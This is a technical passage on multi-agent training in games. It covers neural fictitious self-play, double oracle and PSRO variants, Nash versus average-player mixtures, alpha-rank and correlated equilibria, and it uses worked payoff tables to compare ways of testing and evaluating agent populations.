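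Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, used one neural network for the average strategy and another for the best response, and called the method neural fictitious self-play. An agent plays its average network in 90% of games and its best-response network in the other 10%. The average network learns only from the agent's moves in that 10%, which are stored in a reservoir where each move has the same chance of being kept, however old it is. Those games also give opponents slightly more practice against the agent's newest behaviour, a little like the anticipatory method.

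In Leduc hold'em, neural fictitious self-play reduced exploitability to 0.06. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent trained against other learners of the same kind stayed highly exploitable. The average of its past behaviour was also highly exploitable, because the agents had never trained against that average. In limit Texas hold'em, a full-size poker game, neural fictitious self-play lost to the three best programs from a 2014 competition by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

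A simpler approach is to mix some games against saved copies into ordinary self-play. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the past versions were meant to prevent forgetting, or "strategy collapse". This mix is far from the average player, since fictitious play with 100 stored versions would give the latest one only 1% of the games. The Dota system also kept a score for each past version, which fell when the current agent beat it, so the agent rarely played versions that had become too easy. The AlphaStar team tested fictitious self-play itself in StarCraft II, and those results are covered with its league.

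Robinson's theorem assumes exact best responses, which none of these systems finds. Leslie and Collins (2004) proved in *Generalised weakened fictitious play* that the average still converges if the errors in the responses shrink to zero, however slowly. Shrinking a network's error this way is demanding, but it helps that consecutive rounds are similar. Heinrich and colleagues calculated that a response within ε of the best stays within ε + α(R − ε) after the average moves by a step of α, where R is the range of possible payoffs. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a response that is 0.1 short of the best in round 99 is at most 0.119 short in round 100. A network that continues from its previous weights only has to make up the difference. Their paper left open whether a fixed amount of training per round is enough to guarantee convergence. When Heinrich and Silver added random errors of constant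 size to an otherwise exact version, larger errors gave worse results, but exploitability kept falling in every case.

### Diluted practice, and nothing forgotten

Equal weights keep the weakest early agents in the mixture permanently. If 70 of 100 stored agents are too weak to give a new agent a useful learning signal, about 70% of its practice games are wasted. The Dota system used falling scores to address this problem.

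Dilution slows training even when every response is exact. Cloud and colleagues analysed a ladder game in which each strategy beats the one directly below it, loses to the one above and ties with the rest. The margins are slightly smaller higher up. Self-play climbs one rung per round. Fictitious play has to outweigh its own history before it can move up, so in the lower half of the ladder it stays on rung 2 for two rounds, rung 3 for three rounds, and so on. With 100 rungs, it first plays rung 50 after 1,225 rounds, compared with 49 for self-play. A three-strategy game in a later section shows the same kind of delay on a smaller scale.

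One remedy is to give recent members more weight. Leslie and Collins's theorem allows the weight of each new response to fall more slowly than 1/t, for example as 1/√t, provided it still goes to zero. With 1/√t, most of the weight after 10,000 rounds is on the last few hundred, and that span keeps growing, as the guarantee requires. Neural fictitious self-play diverged when Heinrich and Silver replaced its reservoir with a fixed-size window, which discards the oldest behaviour.

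That result is good evidence for the main strength of the average player, which is that it never drops an opponent. In a population of 100, each member has only 1% of the weight, so a new agent can lose every game to one old member and still win 99% of its games. But if the next several agents also lose to that member, its average score against the population rises. A best response must score at least as well as any existing strategy, so eventually the best response is either the old member's strategy or something better, and the population recovers what its newer agents had forgotten.

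## Training against the Nash mixture

The Nash mixture weights the members of a population by how they do against one another. The weights come from a small optimisation problem over the payoff matrix. A member that loses to everyone gets no weight, so training against this mixture avoids the games against weak opponents that slow training against the average player.

### Computing the mixture

Finding a Nash mixture is a linear program, a problem in which the goal and the conditions are all weighted sums. The program chooses a probability for each member and the largest number v such that the mixture scores at least v against every member. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. In a symmetric zero-sum game the best v is always zero, because neither side has an advantage.

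Suppose a population contains rock, paper, scissors and a novice. Scissors beats paper by 2, every other win is worth 1, and the novice loses to the other three.

| | rock | paper | scissors | novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **novice** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If the mixture gives them probabilities r, p, s and n, it scores

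- p − s − n against rock,
- −r + 2s − n against paper,
- r − 2p − n against scissors,
- r + p + s against the novice.

All four scores must be at least zero. Twice the first score plus the next two equals −4n, so n must be zero and the novice gets no weight. The sum is then zero, so all three scores in it must be zero, which gives p = s and r = 2s. The Nash mixture therefore plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

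Scissors has the highest average score against the four members (1/2, compared with 1/4 for rock), but rock gets the most weight in the Nash mixture, one half, because it beats scissors. Adding a second copy of rock would split that half between the two copies and leave the mixture's play unchanged.

Designers still use this linear program. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies the population loop to heuristics that language models produce, and computes its mixtures with it. Many other systems approximate the mixture with an iterative method, such as multiplicative weights, which repeatedly raises the weights of members that score well and lowers those of members that score badly. One such method, online double oracle, resets all the weights to equal values whenever a new agent joins.

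*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives each new strategy the weight it would have earned if it had been in the population from the start. This takes little computation, because a strategy's total score over the past rounds is the number of rounds times its score against the opponent's average play. If two strategies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one would have earned 3, they are now played 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. A reset would give each of them 1/3. With k strategies and T rounds, the bound on exploitability improves from the order of √(k ln k / T) to √(k / T). The better bound covers only opponents in the discovered population. It also assumes that the loss from adding strategies grows no faster than k, which the paper supports with experiments but does not prove.

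### Double oracle and PSRO, step by step

H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published double oracle in 2003. It is called "double" because each of the two players has an oracle that returns a best response. A symmetric game needs only one population and one oracle. Double oracle follows the loop described earlier, with the Nash mixture as the training mixture and an exact best response as the new agent. The oracle may return any strategy in the full game, and the loop stops when the best response scores zero against the mixture.

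The table follows the loop through the game above, starting with only the novice. Rock, paper and scissors all beat the novice by the same margin, and this run breaks the tie by choosing rock. The best response's score is also the mixture's exploitability.

| Round | Population | Nash mixture | Best response | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | novice | novice | rock | 1 |
| 2 | novice, rock | rock | paper | 1 |
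| 3 | novice, rock, paper | paper | scissors | 2 |
| 4 | all four | 1/2 rock, 1/4 paper, 1/4 scissors | nothing scores above 0 | 0 |

PSRO with a Nash solver is the same loop with a trained network in place of the exact best response. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that solving the matrix is easy, so the running time depends on how hard each response is to find and how many rounds the loop needs. In a transitive game, the Nash mixture is the strongest member, and the loop becomes a form of self-play.

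### Why a winning response is always new

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that if a new agent beats the Nash mixture, no mixture of the existing members can reproduce its results. By the definition of an equilibrium, no existing member scores above zero against the Nash mixture. A mixture of members scores the weighted average of their individual scores, so it cannot score above zero either. In round 3, for example, the novice, rock and paper score −1, −1 and 0 against the all-paper mixture, so every mixture of them scores between −1 and 0, while scissors scores 2.

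The new agent can be a partly trained network, as long as it beats the Nash mixture on average. This helps because exact best responses are rarely available. Training against the average player doesn't guarantee growth, as the example with a second copy of paper showed. Growth also never weakens a population as a whole. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that if one population's mixtures include all of another's, the first does at least as well as the second against any third population when both sides play their equilibrium mixtures.

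In a finite game, the same reasoning shows that double oracle must stop at an equilibrium. In each round, either the population gains a new strategy or nothing in the full game beats the current mixture. Because there are finitely many pure strategies, the loop must stop, and it takes at most as many rounds as there are pure strategies. A symmetric mixture that nothing beats is an equilibrium of the full game. With a neural network, the stopping point is less clear, because a failure to beat the mixture may only mean that training went badly.

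The Nash mixture's advantage is less clear in experiments than in theory. Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods, each limited to the same number of responses, on Colonel Blotto with three battlefields and ten coins and on a continuous variant. Populations trained against the Nash mixture did about as well as those trained against the average player. In Blotto, a self-play run that kept all its past agents slightly outperformed both.

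### Overfitting to a few opponents

The Nash mixture often puts all its weight on a few members. In round 3 of the example, the new agent trains only against paper and never meets rock, which beats it. This does no harm in such a small game, because rock is still in the population and regains weight in the next round. In a long game, the network's behaviour can be close to arbitrary in positions that the mixture never reaches. Some of the resulting losses will appear in the next payoff matrix, but each repair takes another training run.

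Lanctot and colleagues address this by guaranteeing every policy a minimum probability. With K stored policies and one in training, the minimum is γ/(K + 1), where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. For example, with 19 stored policies and γ = 0.4, every policy appears in at least 2% of games. One of their solvers, projected replicator dynamics, enforces this minimum directly. In Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 was best for reducing exploitability, but 0.1 was better for winning against a fixed set of opponents.

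Their laser-tag experiments show that agents can overfit severely without a population. Two agents that learned together lost 34%, 63% and 72% of their reward on three maps when they played agents from a separate run, whereas the population's mixtures lost no more than 15% on any map. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum probability, because the population method differs from independent learning in several ways.

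In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play, but then levelled off and ended higher. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this is because PSRO chooses one policy at the start of each game and keeps it, while fictitious self-play learns an average policy that can mix more accurately at decisions late in the game. A later variant, extensive-form double oracle (2021), chooses a new mixture at each decision point. Against the fixed opponents, PSRO did better than fictitious self-play, perhaps because its policies had practised exploiting specific weaknesses.

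### Stalling at the equilibrium

The loop can also stop too early if the designer wants more than an unbeatable mixture. In the disc game, three agents spaced evenly on a circle around the disc's centre have a Nash mixture that plays exactly like an agent at the centre. Nothing beats this mixture, so training stops, even if the circle is tiny.

Such a population is safe but bad at exploiting mistakes. Suppose the three agents are 0.1 from the centre of a disc with radius 1, and the opponent is at the edge, in the same direction as one of them. The best of the three scores about 0.09 against this opponent, while an agent at the edge could score 1. Balduzzi and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the designer adds a move that always forces a tie. Finding an equilibrium becomes trivial, and the agents may never learn the rest of the game.

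This counts as a failure only if the population is supposed to cover many strategies or win by large margins. Achieving either goal requires changing the training objective, since more training against the same mixture won't help. Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy, rectified Nash, trains each member that has weight in the mixture only against those it beats or ties with.

### Exploitability can rise between rounds

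In the table above, exploitability rises from 1 to 2 when paper joins the population, even though the population has improved. The Nash mixture is all paper because the population's payoffs don't include scissors.

McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) show in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that this can happen repeatedly. In one of their examples, the two players' total exploitability doubles from 2 to 4 after a round of double oracle. In a ten-strategy version, it rises in every round except the last. A designer who stops early, as is normal in large games, may therefore end up with a worse mixture than the one the run started with.

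Their remedy, anytime double oracle, chooses the mixture of existing members that is least exploitable when the opponent can use any strategy in the full game. In round 3, that mixture is half rock and half paper. Paper and scissors each score 1/2 against it, and no mixture of the three members does better. Exploitability falls from 1 to 1/2 instead of rising to 2, and the loop adds scissors, the best response missing from the population. In McAleer and colleagues' example, total exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3. With this method, exploitability can never rise from one round to the next, because every mixture available in one round is still available in the next.

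Computing the least exploitable mixture exactly would require the whole game, so the neural version, anytime PSRO, trains the mixture and its opponent together. The mixture starts with equal weights. A network learns to beat it, and as the network improves, the algorithm shifts weight towards the population members that do best against the network. Once trained, the network joins the population. If each round ends within ε of the least exploitable mixture, exploitability can rise by at most 2ε from one round to the next.

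Anytime PSRO uses the same amount of game experience as ordinary PSRO, but the approximation can be poor. In a tiny version of Battleship, anytime PSRO's exploitability varied more than ordinary PSRO's, possibly because the rounds were too short. McAleer and colleagues also tried keeping the least exploitable Nash mixture found so far. This also prevents exploitability from increasing, but it did slightly worse than anytime PSRO.

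Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, use a similar contest between a restricted mixture and an unrestricted opponent. The contest sets the mixture's weights, so their method doesn't need to play the members against one another to fill in a payoff matrix. On two small poker games, they report a 50-fold speed-up and a 10-fold reduction in data, with exploitability similar to existing methods.

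### Exponentially many rounds

Double oracle must finish in a finite game, but a short set of rules can produce an enormous number of strategies. Zhang and Sandholm use a game in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the bigger number scores 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players pick n − 1. If M is the highest number in the population, the best response is never higher than M + 1, because a larger number would lose the extra point. The highest number in the population therefore rises by at most one per round.

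The players can enter their numbers as k binary digits, one at a time, without seeing each other's choices. The game then needs only a number of states proportional to k, but it has 2ᵏ strategies. Twenty digits give about a million numbers. If both players start at random, the higher of the two is on average two-thirds of the way up, which leaves about 350,000 rounds. The mixture stays substantially exploitable throughout. Adding only responses that improve the score by a minimum amount doesn't help, since every step up is a large improvement.

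Self-play would climb this ladder no faster, and some exponential results are less worrying than others. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player picks a string of k binary digits and the other tries to guess it. The equilibrium mixes all 2ᵏ strings, so an exact solution takes exponentially many rounds, but reaching an exploitability of ε takes about 1/ε rounds. For zero-sum games played on a tree, their exponential example requires every tie between equilibria or best responses to be broken unfavorably. They note that in practice double oracle often reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

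Extensive-form double oracle needs a number of rounds at most polynomial in the size of the game tree. This bound is useful for games with a manageable tree, but not for the number game, because a tree that records every sequence of digits is exponentially large.

Switching to another mixture doesn't solve the general problem either. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied rules that compute the training mixture from the population's own payoffs. The Nash mixture and the average player are both computed this way. They proved that for any such rule and any number of strategies N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or first has to add all N strategies. Roughly speaking, anyone who knows the rule can predict its mixtures and design a game in which each best response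 is unhelpful.

They also proved that a better-informed rule can solve some of these games quickly. If the game has 100 strategies and its equilibrium uses only three, such a rule needs at most five rounds, compared with 99 for the original rule. However, it needs payoffs from the full game. Their practical substitute, Global PSRO, trains several candidate responses against different mixtures. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if that candidate joined the population, and it keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also adds the opponent trained to make that estimate. The candidates share one network to limit computation. In experiments with equal amounts of play, Global PSRO reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO.

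### Deterministic responses to a random equilibrium

Some best response is always deterministic, because the average score of a random policy can't exceed the score of the best deterministic policy it mixes. Double oracle therefore typically adds one deterministic strategy per round, which is inefficient if the equilibrium mixes many strategies. In a large version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium plays every move equally often, a loop that adds only deterministic strategies must add every move, even though a single uniformly random policy would solve the game.

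McAleer and colleagues' Self-Play PSRO is meant to supply such a policy. It extends anytime PSRO by training an opponent, a new strategy and the mixture at the same time. The opponent learns to beat the mixture, the new strategy learns to beat the opponent, and the algorithm adjusts the mixture, which now includes the new strategy. Because the new strategy changes as the opponent does, its average over the round is a stochastic policy, which may roughly approximate an equilibrium. The algorithm adds this average to the population along with the usual best response.

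The changing mixture is essential. When McAleer and colleagues replaced it with a fixed Nash mixture in simple matrix games, the opponent settled on one reply and the new strategy settled on one reply to that, so the average was another deterministic policy. With the changing mixture, exploitability fell much faster than with ordinary or anytime PSRO in a 50-move version of rock-paper-scissors, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and small versions of Battleship.

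The extra strategy learns from the same games as the opponent, so it needs more computation but no extra play. But it makes the mixture harder to learn. Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO, and its exploitability can rise slightly late in training. McAleer and colleagues suggest eventually switching to anytime PSRO but have no principled way to choose when.

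### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least their value of the game, whatever the opponent does. If the game has several equilibria, the players can use strategies from different ones and both keep this guarantee. Neither statement holds in general for games with more players or with payoffs that don't sum to zero.

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. The payoffs sum to zero. All three choosing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches loses 2, and the same is true of tails. A player who follows the heads equilibrium against two who follow the tails equilibrium loses 2 every time. A player who chooses at random can also lose on average, for example by 1 against two players who both choose heads.

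Double oracle can still end at an equilibrium in these games, but this guarantees only that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Which equilibrium the loop finds may depend on its starting point and how it breaks ties, so agents from separate runs may not be compatible. Computing a Nash mixture also becomes much harder, because the linear program no longer applies and no known method is efficient for all such games.

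Fictitious play can also fail in these games. Shapley's example is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and both a loss and a tie score 0. If the players open with different moves, each of them cycles through the three moves in increasingly long runs. In the zero-sum example shown earlier, each run was only two rounds longer than the one before. Here each run eventually becomes about 2.1 times as long as the previous one, so by the time it ends it makes up more than half of the player's history. The player's average strategy therefore keeps swinging between the moves.

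#### Alpha-rank

Alpha-rank, a method for ranking strategies, is an alternative to the Nash mixture. It treats each combination of the players' strategies as a point, with an arrow to another combination wherever a single player could gain by switching. A random walk follows the arrows, with a small chance of stepping backwards, and each combination's weight is the share of time the walk spends there. The weights are unique, so agents don't have to choose between equilibria, and the method works with any number of players. However, the weights describe where repeated switching leads, which need not be a mixture that is safe to play.

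Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, used alpha-rank as the solver in PSRO and found that ordinary best responses can miss the game's solution. In their example, a symmetric zero-sum game with five strategies, X beats each of the others by a tiny margin, while A, B, C and D beat one another by much larger margins. Starting from C, the loop adds D, A and B. The best response to the next mixture is C again, so the loop stops without finding X.

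Their remedy is to choose the response that beats the largest share of the mixture, regardless of the margin. X beats all of it, while B, the next best, beats half. A Nash solver with ordinary best responses would also find X, because X scores above zero against the Nash mixture and no existing member can. The reason to use alpha-rank is therefore that Nash mixtures are hard to compute or choose between in some games. In poker games with three to five players, Muller and colleagues found instances where alpha-rank converged faster than approximate Nash solvers.

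#### Correlated equilibria

The other main alternative lets players coordinate through a shared signal. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give the example of a traffic light. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction. A driver who goes while the other waits scores 1, a driver who waits scores 0, and if both go they crash and score −10 each. In the Nash equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each goes one time in 11 and scores 0 on average. If a light tells one driver to go and the other to wait, and each is equally likely to be told to go, both score 1/2 on average.

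Neither driver gains by ignoring the light. Always going scores 1 or −10 with equal probability, an average of −4.5, and always waiting scores 0. A distribution over joint choices is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the others follow their signals. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition. Unlike Nash equilibria, coarse correlated equilibria can be computed with a linear program for any number of players, although the program grows with the number of joint choices.

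Joint PSRO keeps a population for each player. In each iteration, a solver computes a coarse correlated equilibrium over the combinations of their members, and each player trains a response to the other players' part of that distribution. The loop stops when no response gains more than a set amount. With exact responses, it converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game.

Liu and colleagues made this more efficient by storing every policy in a single network, so that new policies can reuse old skills. Training one policy can then change the others, so their method penalises any departure from a frozen copy of the earlier policies. In small games with exact solvers, it converged about as fast as exact joint PSRO.

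The result is useful only if the players still have a shared signal when they play. Without one, drivers who each follow their own part of the traffic-light solution independently go half the time. They crash in a quarter of their meetings and score −2.25 on average, which is worse than always waiting.

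## Beating the average player and beating the Nash mixture are different tests

A new agent can beat the average player and lose to the Nash mixture, or beat the Nash mixture and lose to the average player. Designers can run three different tests on a new agent, and they are easy to confuse. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the agent

- **beats the average player** if its mean score against the members of the population is above zero,
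- **outscores the average member** if it scores higher against the Nash mixture than the members do on average,
- **beats the Nash mixture** if its score against that mixture is above zero.

### Four agents and two newcomers

Suppose a population has four members. R, P and S play rock-paper-scissors with one another, and W is a weak agent that loses to all three. Every win is worth 1.

| | R | P | S | W |
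|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **P** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **S** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **W** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The average player plays each agent in a quarter of games. The Nash mixture plays R, P and S a third of the time each and never plays W. Against the Nash mixture, R, P and S score 0 and W scores −1, an average of −0.25, so a new agent must score above −0.25 to outscore the average member.

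Agent X beats W by 1 and loses to R, P and S by 0.2 each. It scores (1 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2)/4 = 0.1 against the average player and −0.2 against the Nash mixture. Agent Y beats R, P and S by 0.1 each and loses to W by 1. It scores (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 1)/4 = −0.175 against the average player and 0.1 against the Nash mixture. A designer who tests new agents against the average player would keep X and reject Y, while one who tests them against the Nash mixture would keep Y and reject X.

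### Which results imply which

An agent that beats the Nash mixture also scores higher against it than the average member does. No member scores above zero against the mixture, so the members' mean score is at most zero, and any positive score exceeds it. These six agents show that no other implication holds among the three tests.

| Agent | Against each of R, P, S | Against W | Against the average player | Against the Nash mixture | Outscores the average member? |
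|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| X | −0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | yes |
| Y | 0.1 | −1 | −0.175 | 0.1 | yes |
| Z | −0.3 | 1 | 0.025 | −0.3 | no |
| T | −0.2 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.2 | yes |
| U | −0.3 | 0 | −0.225 | −0.3 | no |

Z beats the average player but doesn't outscore the average member, while Y outscores the average member but doesn't beat the average player. X does both but loses to the Nash mixture.

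Whether the tests disagree depends on the population. Without W, the average player and the Nash mixture would be identical and all three tests would give the same answer. In a transitive game, beating the average player and outscoring the average member both mean having a rating above the population's mean. Beating the Nash mixture is harder because it means having a higher rating than the best member. So an agent like Y, which beats the Nash mixture but loses to the average player, can occur only in a game with a cycle. Here, Y beats R, R beats W and W beats Y.

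An agent already in the population can pass two of the tests. R scores 0.25 against the average player, more than X does, and 0 against the Nash mixture, above the average member's −0.25. A copy of R would therefore look like progress on both tests, but it could not beat the Nash mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that an agent can beat the Nash mixture only if no mixture of existing members can reproduce it.

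A designer can get the same guarantee from the average player by raising the pass mark. An agent that scores above 0.25 against the average player scores higher against it than any member, or any mixture of members, does. X scores only 0.1. The existing Nash mixture does as well as X against W and better than X against R, P and S, so X doesn't improve on what the population can already do.

### How a weak opponent drops out and returns

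If the designer adds X to the population, the Nash mixture stays the same, because it already beats X by 0.2 and so gives X no weight. But the average player changes, because X now appears in a fifth of its games.

Adding Y changes the Nash mixture considerably. Let r be the probability of each of R, P and S, and let w and y be the probabilities of W and Y. The mixture scores

- 0.1y − w against each of R, P and S,
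- 3r − y against W,
- w − 0.3r against Y.

The mixture's score against each member can't be negative, and its average score against itself is zero. If every member has some weight, all of these scores must be zero, which gives y = 3r and w = 0.3r. The probabilities must sum to 1, so 3r + w + y = 6.3r = 1 and r = 10/63.

| Member | Weight before Y | Weight after Y |
|---|---|---|
| R, P and S (each) | 1/3 | 10/63 |
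| W | 0 | 1/21 |
| Y | – | 10/21 |

W had no weight while every other member beat it, but it returns because it is the only member that beats Y. Without W, the Nash mixture would be all Y, since Y beats R, P and S. W would beat that mixture by 1. A weight of about 5% on W is enough to prevent this, because Y's advantage over the others is small.

Training against the original Nash mixture can produce an agent like Y. That mixture never uses W, so a learner's training results don't suffer if it forgets how to beat W. Once Y joins the population and the designer recomputes the mixture, the next learner meets W in one game out of 21. The average player would have used W in a quarter of games from the start, and Y would have done badly in training.

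The designer must have kept W for the repair to work. Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory has a limited reserve for agents that currently have no weight. If the reserve is full, the obvious ways to make room are to delete the lowest scorer or the agent that has had the least weight, and either rule would delete W before Y arrives.

Designers have a good reason to delete agents, because measuring payoffs takes many games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game with four players, ten strategies per player and 1,000 test games for each combination. Filling in the payoffs for one new round takes about 3.4 million games, while training a new agent takes about 10,000. The paper's method keeps a fixed number of strategies and estimates payoffs from the training games.

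They advise against deleting the strategy with the lowest average payoff, because it may be the one that beats a dominant strategy. They instead sort the strategies into Nash clusters and delete the one with the smallest weight in the last cluster. With room for only four agents, this rule would still delete W when Y arrives, because all five agents would be in a single cluster and W would have the smallest weight. The Nash mixture of the remaining agents would be all Y. They found a limit of 30 strategies suitable for two small card games, and in one of those games their rule did better than deleting strategies at random. A larger limit makes this kind of loss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

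### Duplicate agents

Populations often contain agents that play almost identically, for example because a training program saved copies while the learner was barely changing. Duplicates change the average player but not how the Nash mixture plays. The table shows the effect of varying the number of copies of W.

| Copies of W | Share of the average player's games that use W | X against the average player | Y against the average player | Average member against the Nash mixture |
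|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.1 | −0.175 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.28 | −0.34 | −0.4 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.64 | −0.67 | −0.7 |

X scores −0.2 and Y scores 0.1 against the Nash mixture in every row. X goes from losing to winning easily against the average player, although neither X nor its opponents have improved.

Duplicates can also change the result of the test of outscoring the average member. The opponent in this test is the Nash mixture, but the pass mark is an average over members. Z fails when the population has one copy of W and passes when it has two. With seven copies, an agent that loses to the Nash mixture by 0.6 passes.

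*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating method clone invariant if adding a copy of a strategy leaves all existing ratings unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. Average scores and Elo ratings lack this property. Nash averaging, which rates agents by their scores against a Nash mixture, has it in two-player zero-sum games. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests this property by adding eight clones to a set of eight agents and measuring how accurately each algorithm still ranks the originals.

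Copies of a member share its weight in the Nash mixture, as in the earlier example with a second copy of rock, so an agent's weight is a poor measure of its strength. Any split between the copies gives an equilibrium. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) choose the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly.

Real networks are rarely exact copies, and small differences between them can change the mixture a lot. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues give an example in which a tiny change in the results moves the mixture from an even split between two agents to only one of them. The mixture's quality changes more gradually. If every entry in the payoff matrix is within 0.02 of its true value, no member can beat the resulting mixture by more than 0.02.

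Leaderboards for language models have a similar problem with duplicate prompts. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which one leading model did badly. After 250 additions, that model fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in their equilibrium ranking even after 500. The same model judged the answers and may have favoured its own, but both rankings used the same judgements.

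In a simulation by the same team, when developers added whichever new model had the highest Elo rating, the models gradually specialised in the skills most common in the prompts. When developers used equilibrium ratings instead, the models improved across a wider range of skills. Training against the average player has the same bias towards whatever is most common in the population.

But sensitivity to duplicates can be useful, and fictitious play needs it. In the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors beats paper by 2, fictitious play approaches the Nash mixture by adding rock to its record more often than paper or scissors. Without duplicates, the average would stay at one third each of rock, paper and scissors, and scissors would keep beating it by 1/3.

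### Choosing a test

Beating the average player is the most relevant test if the agent will face opponents similar to the stored ones, in similar proportions. This might be true of a program that plays both beginners and experts, where X would do better than Y. The test also takes little computation because it needs no payoff matrix. It can catch cases of forgetting that the Nash mixture misses, such as Y's loss to W, but in a large population the average can hide a loss to a single member. Duplicates should be removed first, unless they reflect how often the agent will meet each kind of opponent.

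Outscoring the average member is a weak test because poor members lower the average. The scores are still useful for ranking agents that all lose to the Nash mixture, such as X and Z. Some training methods centre payoffs on the population mean by subtracting the average member's score, which changes which scores are positive but not their order.

Beating the Nash mixture is the best of the three tests for deciding whether a new agent adds something to the population, but it isn't designed to find the best single agent. Among the population's members and the two newcomers, X has the best worst case: it loses by at most 0.2, while each of the others loses to someone by 1. A designer who must field one agent instead of sampling from a mixture may reasonably prefer X.

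A small advantage over the Nash mixture also takes many games to confirm. If every game ends in a win or a loss, Y's score of 0.1 means it wins 55% of the time. After 100 games, the standard error is also about 0.1, and it takes about 400 games for the standard error to fall to half the score.

Requiring a win can also reject a useful agent. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) proves that if a population lacks part of a full-game equilibrium, at least one of the missing strategies does not lose to the population's Nash mixture, but that strategy may only tie. Suppose the population contains only agent A, and the full game also has B and C. C beats A, B beats C, and A and B tie. Nothing beats B, but B fails the test because it only ties with A. If the designer adds C instead, B can pass in the next round.

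All three tests depend on what the population already contains. If W were the only member, X would pass all three with a score of 1. The tests also can't measure an agent's value against opponents that don't exist yet. If W had been tested when the population was only R, P and S, it would have failed every test, even though it is the only member that beats Y.

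## Training against one mixture and evaluating against another

Every round of the population loop uses a rule to pick training opponents. A separate rule can pick an evaluation mixture over the stored agents whenever the designer wants a score, so changing that rule requires no retraining. Many researchers still use the same rule for both. Wang and colleagues suggest this habit comes from online learning, where it's natural to judge a method by its own solution.

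Wang and colleagues found the same habit in OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games and learning algorithms, which scored each run with the rule that had trained it. They could often tell from a published graph which rule its makers had used, because the curve for fictitious play swings up and down when judged by the Nash mixture but is smooth when judged by the average player.

### A three-strategy game

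Wang and colleagues show what can go wrong with a game that has three strategies.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

B beats both of the others, so the only equilibrium is to always play B. Both methods start with A. The best response to A is C, which scores 3, while B scores only 0.1.

After that, the two methods diverge. Double oracle trains against the Nash mixture of A and C, which is all C, and the best response is B. Fictitious play trains against an even mix of A and C. C scores 1.5 against this mix and B scores 1.05, so fictitious play adds a second copy of C. The average is then two-thirds C, which makes B the best response, so fictitious play finds the winning strategy one round after double oracle.

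The table gives the exploitability of each population's Nash mixture and average player. Wang and colleagues add the two players' values, which doubles every figure.

| Round | Double oracle's population | Nash mixture | Average player | Fictitious play's population | Nash mixture | Average player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 3 | A | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | A, C | 2 | 1.5 | A, C | 2 | 1.5 |
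| 3 | A, B, C | 0 | 0.7 | A, C, C | 2 | 1.37 |
| 4 | (stopped) | | | A, B, C, C | 0 | 1.03 |
| 5 | | | | A, B, B, C, C | 0 | 0.82 |

The two populations are identical in round 2. But if we score each method with its own mixture, double oracle gets 2 and fictitious play gets 1.5, so fictitious play appears to be ahead. If we score both with the same column, they tie in round 2 and double oracle is ahead in round 3, whichever column we choose.

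The same thing happened in a larger game with 100 strategies per player and random whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. Averaged over ten starting points, fictitious play looked better than double oracle for about the first 30 rounds when each was scored with its own mixture.

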